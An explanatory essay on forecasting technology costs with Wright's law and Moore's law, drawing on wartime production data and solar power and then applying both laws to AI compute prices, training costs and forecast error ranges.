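| War Department contracts | 10 monthly indices | Contract prices |

Output of the Ford M-20 armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped dramatically by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This is evidence against annual production being the main cause of the labour savings. At Boeing's B-17 plant, by contrast, productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled back production, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer say that this result does not generalise in their data. The M-20 alone can't separate the effects of experience and time, because both kept increasing. Separating them requires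 data on many products whose experience grew at different speeds.

Across the three datasets, experience and time each accounted for roughly half of the average fall in cost. If a product's cost is falling by 10% a year, half of it due to experience, and a government doubles the growth rate of cumulative production, the cost should then fall by about 15% a year. Wright's law, if fully causal, would predict about 20%, and Moore's law would still predict 10%.

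The even split need not hold in peacetime. In the regression, the contribution of experience is the exponent multiplied by the growth of cumulative production, which was exceptionally fast for many wartime products. If cumulative production grew more slowly and the exponent stayed the same, experience would contribute less each year. Time might also contribute less, since its contribution in these data includes anything that improved production everywhere during the war.

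The results also depend on how much experience producers had before the war, which the researchers often had to estimate. American manufacturers built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so the researchers credited every aircraft model with prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. The P-61 Black Widow, with 680 built, was therefore credited with 136 planes at the start. Its cumulative production then grew by a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. Counting from the first P-61 instead gives more than nine doublings. The same fall in cost would imply a much higher learning rate over 2.6 doublings than over nine.

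"Experience" may also include research or new machinery that arrived as production grew. Machinery especially affects the labour series, because a new machine reduces labour hours even if it costs more than it saves. Thompson collected better figures on capital in the yards that built Liberty cargo ships and found that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from more equipment, so earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning. The munitions and contract data avoid this problem by measuring cost or price, but the munitions data have only two cost figures per product.

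The effect of experience also varied widely, with some products getting much cheaper and others barely changing, so the average is a poor predictor of what subsidizing any one product would do. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recommend stimulating demand only where a product's own history shows a strong link between experience and cost.

Although weapons became cheaper, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Both findings can be true because a car maker that switches to tanks may start out very inefficient and improve quickly, while still producing less from its workers and machines than it did before the switch. A government weighing a large, sudden stimulus should count that initial loss too.

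### Where the question stands

The wartime study supports the view that increasing production lowers costs, but Baumgärtner and Farmer note that a simple exponential trend predicted costs in the same data about as well as Wright's law. They call the choice between the two laws an open question and use Moore's law for their main forecasts because it is simpler.

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law will matter more when the growth of solar power slows. It must slow, because they calculate that at current exponential rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower growth. The Wright's law forecast is up to almost twice as high, but the difference is still small compared with the uncertainty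 in either forecast.

Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* (2025) reviewed a decade of this research and cited work in progress on forecasting how fast technologies spread. Such forecasts would supply the future production figures that Wright's law needs, whereas the backtests used historical ones. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) have since developed a method for technologies whose use follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off. Their 90% range for solar electricity in 2050 is 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. If cumulative production varied by the same factor, the solar exponent of 0.38 would imply a nearly threefold range in cost, even if Wright's law held perfectly.

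## Forecasting the cost of AI compute

The backtests included transistors and DRAM but not the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Several forecasters have applied the same two laws to AI compute, the processing power these chips supply. Their forecasts are easy to misread because "the cost of AI compute" can refer to four quantities, two of which have recently risen and two of which have fallen.

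### What has become cheaper and what hasn't

Hardware price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). The cost per unit of performance, which is comparable to the unit costs in the backtests, therefore fell by about 33% a year. The cost of DRAM fell by 36% a year in Lafond and colleagues' data, so the decline for AI chips is fast but not unusual for computer hardware.

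Rental prices, by contrast, have risen. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, reports that the price of an hour on a chip had risen by about 30% that year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rental prices depend on how scarce chips are as well as on how good the technology is, so the price of an hour on the same chip can rise.

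When chips are scarce, rental prices can also fail to reflect technical progress. Akash Network, which sells cloud computing, puts the median on-demand rate in August 2026 at $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $7.98 for Nvidia's newer B300. Epoch AI counts a B300 as about 2.5 H100s in its sales data, so renting the newer chip saved only 7% per operation. At Epoch's estimated purchase prices, $26,000 for the H100 and $43,000 for the B300, a buyer would have got about 50% more operations per dollar from the B300.

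The total cost of a frontier training run, the computation that produces one of the most advanced models, is the unit cost multiplied by the number of operations, and developers keep using more operations. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while training costs grow 3.5-fold each year. These figures are consistent, since dividing the fivefold growth by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from cheaper hardware gives about 3.4. The world's total spending on solar panels can likewise rise for decades while each panel gets cheaper.

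Finally, one can forecast the price of a fixed level of AI ability. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other milestones the factor ranged from 9 to 900, and the fastest falls were so recent that they may not last. This price resembles a unit cost because the buyer gets the same quality each year, but it reflects better software and changes in sellers' margins as well as cheaper chips. In summer 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Hardware doesn't improve that much in a few months. A yearly factor of 40 is also far outside the range of the backtested technologies, so their error statistics are little help in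 forecasting this price.

### Forecasts based on time

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) applied a generalised Moore's law to hardware, assuming that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years. It estimated each AI system's training cost by taking the hardware price from that trend for the system's date and multiplying it by the system's training compute. It then forecast when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extrapolating the cost growth rate for all systems gave 2032. The best guess was later, 2040, with a 90% range of 2033 to 2062, because costs had grown more slowly for the largest systems. This best guess assumed a cost of $380 million in 2025, growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

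At the current growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the same starting cost would reach $233 billion in about 2030. The error so far is mainly in estimating how much companies are willing to spend, which neither law covers.

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model also relies on a time trend. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built it in 2020 to estimate when somebody could afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would dramatically speed up world economic growth. The model estimates the compute this training would need, partly by analogy with biology, and combines the estimate with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and software efficiency. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years from 2025 to 2100, and flagged the hardware forecast as the least robust in the report.

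Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, predicted a slower fall in prices in a 2022 tournament. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) derived a halving time of 4.1 years from their median price forecasts for 2024 and 2050. Over 25 years, the price of compute would fall by a factor of about 1,000 with a 2.5-year halving time and about 70 with a 4.1-year halving time.

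Part of this disagreement arose because the tournament question was about a chip's retail price at launch, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get and for efficiency gains specific to machine learning. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about whether new technologies such as optical computing would make compute much cheaper in the longer term. Some forecasters used outdated prices, so they predicted future costs above what chips already cost.

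The superforecasters also expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. When the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into the model, the model's median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090. Cotra's median was 2050 in 2020, and she revised it to 2040 in 2022. The spending inputs changed the date the most, followed by hardware prices.

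By 2023 a dollar already bought more compute than either Cotra or the superforecasters had forecast for 2024 or 2025. Cotra's forecast was closer, and the estimated value was outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. The superforecasters had also forecast that the largest training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, which was already too low by 2023. Price-performance has since doubled every 1.7 years, faster than either Cotra or the superforecasters assumed, but three years of data are too few to judge a forecast that runs to 2100.

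### ARK's forecast based on production

The investment firm ARK Invest used Wright's law to project that AI training costs would fall by 75% a year until 2030. ARK's funds invest in technology companies, so it benefits when investors expect rapid progress. The projection makes sense only for the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability, because the total cost of frontier training runs has been rising.

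On that reading, it has held up well. A 75% annual fall in cost is a fourfold improvement. Hardware provides a factor of 1.49, so software has to provide another factor of about 2.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast software reduces the compute needed for a given result, ranging from about 2.8 to 4 times a year. Combined with Epoch's hardware trend, these estimates imply that costs fall by 76% to 83% a year.

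This is weak evidence for Wright's law, because a steady improvement over time would fit equally well. If cumulative computing capacity triples each year, a 75% annual fall implies a learning rate of 58%, compared with 38% for DRAM. A rate that high mostly reflects software progress, which doesn't necessarily depend on how many chips factories have made.

These forecasts share a formula with the 2013 paper but are not based on its results, and none of them uses Farmer and Lafond's error ranges. Epoch's 2023 range came from regressions and judgement, the tournament's came from differences between forecasters, and ARK's projection is a single rate.

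### If production growth slows

To see how far a slowdown in production would separate the two laws' forecasts for AI compute, take the 2.5-year doubling time and Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips has grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. By Sahal's identity, the Wright exponent is the ratio of the two growth rates in logarithms:

$$w = \frac{\ln 2 / 2.5}{\ln 2.3} = \frac{0.277}{0.833} = 0.33.$$

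This implies a learning rate of about 21%. If cumulative capacity then grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year, Wright's law predicts that log cost will fall by $0.33 \times \ln 1.3 = 0.087$ a year. Price-performance would then take about 8 years to double, while Moore's law still predicts 2.5 years.

Newer figures widen the gap between the two laws' forecasts. Price-performance now grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Because both growth rates are higher, the exponent and learning rate barely change, at 0.36 and 22%. But if the stock grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, price-performance would double every 7.3 years under Wright's law, compared with every 1.7 years under Moore's.

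A sudden drop to 1.3 is an extreme case. If the stock has just tripled, two-thirds of all the capacity ever made was made in the past year. For the stock to grow by only 30% the next year, output would have to fall by more than half. The table shows how many times more performance a dollar would buy after five years in this case and in milder ones.

| Production over the next five years | Moore's law | Wright's law |
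|---|---|---|
| Cumulative capacity triples every year | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Annual output grows 2.5 times a year | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Annual output stays flat | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Cumulative capacity grows 1.3 times a year | 7.3 | 1.6 |

The Wright's law column assumes that production causes all of the improvement. If production accounted for only half of it, as in the wartime data, the doubling time in the last row would be 2.8 years instead of 7.3.

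### How wrong a five-year forecast could be

Farmer and Lafond's error formula needs a volatility, and AI chips have too short a record to estimate one well. In Epoch AI's data, the price-performance of the chips bought each year rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. The standard deviation of these two changes, in natural logarithms, is 0.31. Two observations are a very weak basis for an estimate, but the line Farmer and Lafond fitted across technologies gives a similar value, about 0.33, for a technology improving this fast. The calculation here assumes a volatility of 0.3.

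For a five-year forecast from two past changes, the expected squared error is

$$0.3^2\left(5 + \frac{5^2}{2}\right) = 1.575.$$

The square root is about 1.25, which corresponds to a factor of 3.5. The central forecast is that a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much performance, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2.1 to 26 times. With ten past changes and the same volatility, the factor would be 2.3 and the range about 3.2 to 17 times. Even these ranges may be too narrow, since the formula understated the errors in Farmer and Lafond's test.

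With data on only two past changes, the 1.6-fold improvement that Wright's law predicts in the sharpest slowdown is 1.2 standard deviations below the Moore's law forecast. Someone who used Moore's law and accounted for its forecast errors would have to treat that outcome as quite possible.

The formula also assumes that each year's shock is independent, which fits chips poorly because they improve in generations. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled by the end of 2025 as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who extended the 6% trend would have expected a gain of 9% over those 18 months. Manufacturers' launch schedules are probably a better guide than either law over short horizons.

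### Choosing a unit for computing

The 2013 backtest required an unchanging functional unit, and a chip isn't one. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but Epoch AI credits it with roughly 200 times the performance, so the price per operation has fallen by a factor of about 37. Transistors were a unit in the backtests, but a buyer of AI compute cares how much work the transistors do, and designers can get more operations from the same number of them by using less precise arithmetic.

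Compute per dollar also depends on how operations are defined. Epoch AI's price-performance series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, and on this measure the GB300 provides 2.3 times as much per dollar as an H100. Epoch's count of world capacity uses 8-bit operations, a format now common in both training and everyday use, and on this measure the closely related B300 provides only about 1.5 times as much per dollar as an H100. The gap is probably due to the newer chips being especially fast at lower precision, which helps only if the model works well with it.

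Even a precise count of operations may not reflect what users get, because memory, networking and software affect how much of a chip's peak speed they can use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

Wright's law has a further problem when production is measured in operations, because a better chip design both lowers the cost of each operation and raises the number produced. If a factory makes the same number of chips at the same price every year, and each year's chips are 50% faster, the cost per operation falls by a third a year, while cumulative production in operations eventually grows by 50% a year. The exponent is then 1 and the learning rate 50%, even though the factory's yearly output of chips never grew. This effect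 is large enough to matter for AI chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) that Broadcom shipped grew by about 65%, while the computing power shipped doubled. Measuring production in chips avoids the problem, but it treats an old chip and a new one as the same product.

### Margins and the memory shortage

Epoch's prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's large profit, while its prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are closer to what the two companies pay their manufacturers. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 5.9 times the price-performance of an H100. If all spending went to GB300s one year and half of it moved to the TPU v6e the next, average price-performance would rise by 76% without any new technology. If Nvidia raised its margin, the figures would show slower progress even though its chips cost no more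 to make.

The 2026 memory chip shortage is another test of the forecasts. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, and SemiAnalysis reports that AI demand has pushed up DRAM prices, whose long decline was part of the evidence for both laws. Akash Network cites a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that server DRAM contract prices would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 and keep rising through late 2027. It also cites news reports of price increases of 15% to 17% on Nvidia systems shipping in early 2027. Akash sells cloud computing, so it has an interest in persuading customers to lock in today's rates.

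A 16% price increase would reduce a year's gain in price-performance from 49% to about 28%. The shock is 0.15 in logarithms, half the assumed volatility, so the error formula already allows for shocks of this size. It is less clear whether the increase will last. If new memory factories can eventually relieve the shortage, a trend-line forecast may be more accurate than a random walk. Epoch's price-performance series ends in 2025, so its 49% growth rate does not reflect the shortage.

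### Forecasting production

Wright's law requires a forecast of production, which is hard to make for AI compute because the recent growth rate depends on the period measured. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Its later estimate, for the period since 2024, is a factor of 2.5 a year, because it excludes a surge in 2023 when sales grew roughly sixfold. If cumulative production grew at these two rates for five years, the totals would differ by a factor of four. With an exponent of 0.36, the forecasts of price-performance would differ by a factor of about 1.7.

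Production, measured in operations, also depends on the price that the forecaster is trying to predict. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year. Together, these would increase the computing power sold by a factor of 2.5 a year, which matches recent growth. If chips improved more slowly, the same spending would buy less computing power, and under Wright's law that would slow progress further.

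This feedback also makes the 1.3 scenario more plausible as a long-run rate than as a sudden change. With an exponent of 0.36, computing capacity can keep growing by a factor of 1.3 a year if spending grows about 18% a year. Spending can't rise by 70% a year for long. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and five more years of 70% growth would multiply it by 14. Epoch argues that compute growth will have to slow within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.
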